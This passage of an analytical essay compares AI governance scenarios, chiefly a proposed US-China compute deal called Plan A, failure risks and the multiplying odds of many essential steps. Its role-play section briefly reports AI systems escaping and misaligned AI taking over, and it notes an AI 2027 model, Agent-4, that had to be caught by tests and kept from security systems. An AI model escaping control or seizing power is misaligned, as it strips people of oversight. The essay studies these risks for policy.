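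The writers don't expect the deal to last forever. Alexander notes that nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow held for decades before they lapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The writers prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown (Plan S) mainly because they think a shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. Kokotajlo might switch to Plan S if it were more politically feasible and more stable.

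### What happens if the deal fails

A failed deal could leave the world in more danger than no deal. Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 in the scenario, and by another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

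speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Destroying the data centres would prevent this, but Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough or that leaders would give the order. Just as nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the other side would strike back, a country would leave a cheating rival's data centres alone for fear of losing its own. The country would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots to stop it from rebuilding, which by the 2030s would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

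Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when, in the scenario, it holds 35 percent of the world's computing power and China holds 20 percent. Both countries also have older chips in storage. If China responded with an attack that only the stored chips survived, the American share would rise to 80 percent and the Chinese share would fall to 8 percent. China would have wrecked its own economy and fallen further behind, and the Americans might already have copied their best model to safety. China's leaders would still have a reason to attack if they believed the intelligence explosion was likely to kill everyone, but they might have only hours to decide.

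Plan A spreads authority and keeps most of its steps reversible, but it could still lead to a point where one government's choice decides the whole outcome. The stakes of that choice rise each year that the countries add computing power.

Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that cheats, without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would give AI systems an extremely dangerous power well before 2040. Another suggestion is to stop adding computing power and let capabilities rise through slow improvements in software. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could build more data centres later, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. As in the redwood example, the reason for waiting is to keep options open.

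The software route has its own problems, because rivals can steal new methods more easily than they can hide thousands of chips, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that don't. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure, and broadly supports Plan A. If an uncontrolled race already had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse, but if the chance were 10 percent, a failed deal could do great harm.

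### Odds and exercises

The writers give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. These estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

The deal may also come too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. On that estimate, the president in the story has about an even chance of taking office before the takeoff that the deal is meant to control. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. The work could then start earlier, and a failed summit would do less damage because some rules would already be in force.

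The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In most of them, the players start a few months before AI automates AI research and do what they think their characters would do. The leaders in these exercises often change their minds abruptly after an incident such as an AI system escaping, and then cooperate to shut AI down, usually too late.

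About ten of the exercises began after the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but several still ended badly. In roughly two, the countries limited computing power without opening up the research and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AI systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

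The players were guessing, and people who already believed in the danger set the rules, so the exercises can't give reliable odds. But all of these players started after the choice that Plan A treats as crucial had been made, and their scenarios still ended very differently.

### The scenarios compared

Other writers have described forks that nobody in particular controls. *The future of AI*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In one, "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds back progress and American investment stalls. By 2027 people are running smaller, cheaper models on their own machines. CFG then gives two alternatives for 2029, "A Bright Winter" and "Decentralised Mayhem". In "A Bright Winter", the hopeful one, slower, decentralised AI brings resilience, trust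 and wide access.

The table applies the four conditions to the main moments in these scenarios.

| Moment | Do a few people decide? | Do the options diverge strongly? | Does the result last? | Can people correct it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: vote to continue | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a short time |
| AI 2027: vote to slow down | Yes | Yes | Only if later choices go well | Yes |
| Close rivals: order to shut down Agent-4 | Yes | Less, because DeepCent already has a copy | Uncertain | Partly |
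| Plan A: deal in 2029 | Yes | Yes | Only while both countries keep to it | Yes |
| Plan A: response to cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Plan A: handover around 2040 | Yes | Yes, if the AI may be misaligned | Yes | Probably not |
| CFG: The Plateau | No | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |

The two moments that come closest to meeting all the conditions happen late, when AI is already very fast or people are about to give it lasting power. Early choices, such as signing the deal, look less final because people can still reverse or waste them. Christiano's story of a slow decline would fail the test at the start, because no small group in it decides anything important.

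### Ten steps instead of one

The difference between one fateful choice and a series of important ones is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a good outcome requires ten steps to go right, each with an independent 90 percent chance.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 35% |
| 100% at one step, 90% at the other nine | 39% |
| 95% at every step | 60% |
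| 99% at every step | 90% |

Making one step certain adds only four percentage points, while halving the chance of failure at every step adds 25. People could achieve the same 25-point improvement without changing the steps if they learned to repair half of the failures.

Each of the ten steps is still very important. If people fail at one, the chance of a good outcome falls to zero, and if they succeed at it, the chance is 39 percent. A story in which nine steps go well and only the tenth is in doubt makes that step seem to be worth 100 percentage points instead of 39, because success there leads to a good ending and failure to a bad one.

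When a plot has only one branch, readers can easily forget that its other steps might have gone differently. In the slower ending of AI 2027, for example, officials who could seize power hold back, and researchers solve problems very quickly.

Like the routes to a point of no return, the ten steps are unlikely to be independent, since a government that negotiates a good treaty will probably also enforce it well. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of success would be 90 percent. People could then learn a lot about their prospects from an early success, even if it didn't cause the later ones.

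The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work, but then decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is. The initial concern was sound, but it applies to any plan with many essential steps, so it is more useful to compare Plan A with other plans and consider what happens under each when a step fails. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown. The multiplication above doesn't account for this kind of recovery.

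Writers still have good reasons to use a single branch. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible endings, too many to write or read. A single branch also works a little like an experiment, because it changes one thing and keeps the earlier events the same. The detail is useful too. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals turn out not to work when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

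A simple plot is also easier to remember. Mowshowitz expected most people to reduce Plan A to a few key sentences, and the Axios news report *First look* summed up its advice as "slow everything down". But readers may prepare for the dramatic vote and neglect the work that would make it matter. In AI 2027, somebody who wanted the committee to choose well would have had to start months earlier, by funding the tests that caught Agent-4 and keeping Agent-4 away from the company's security systems.
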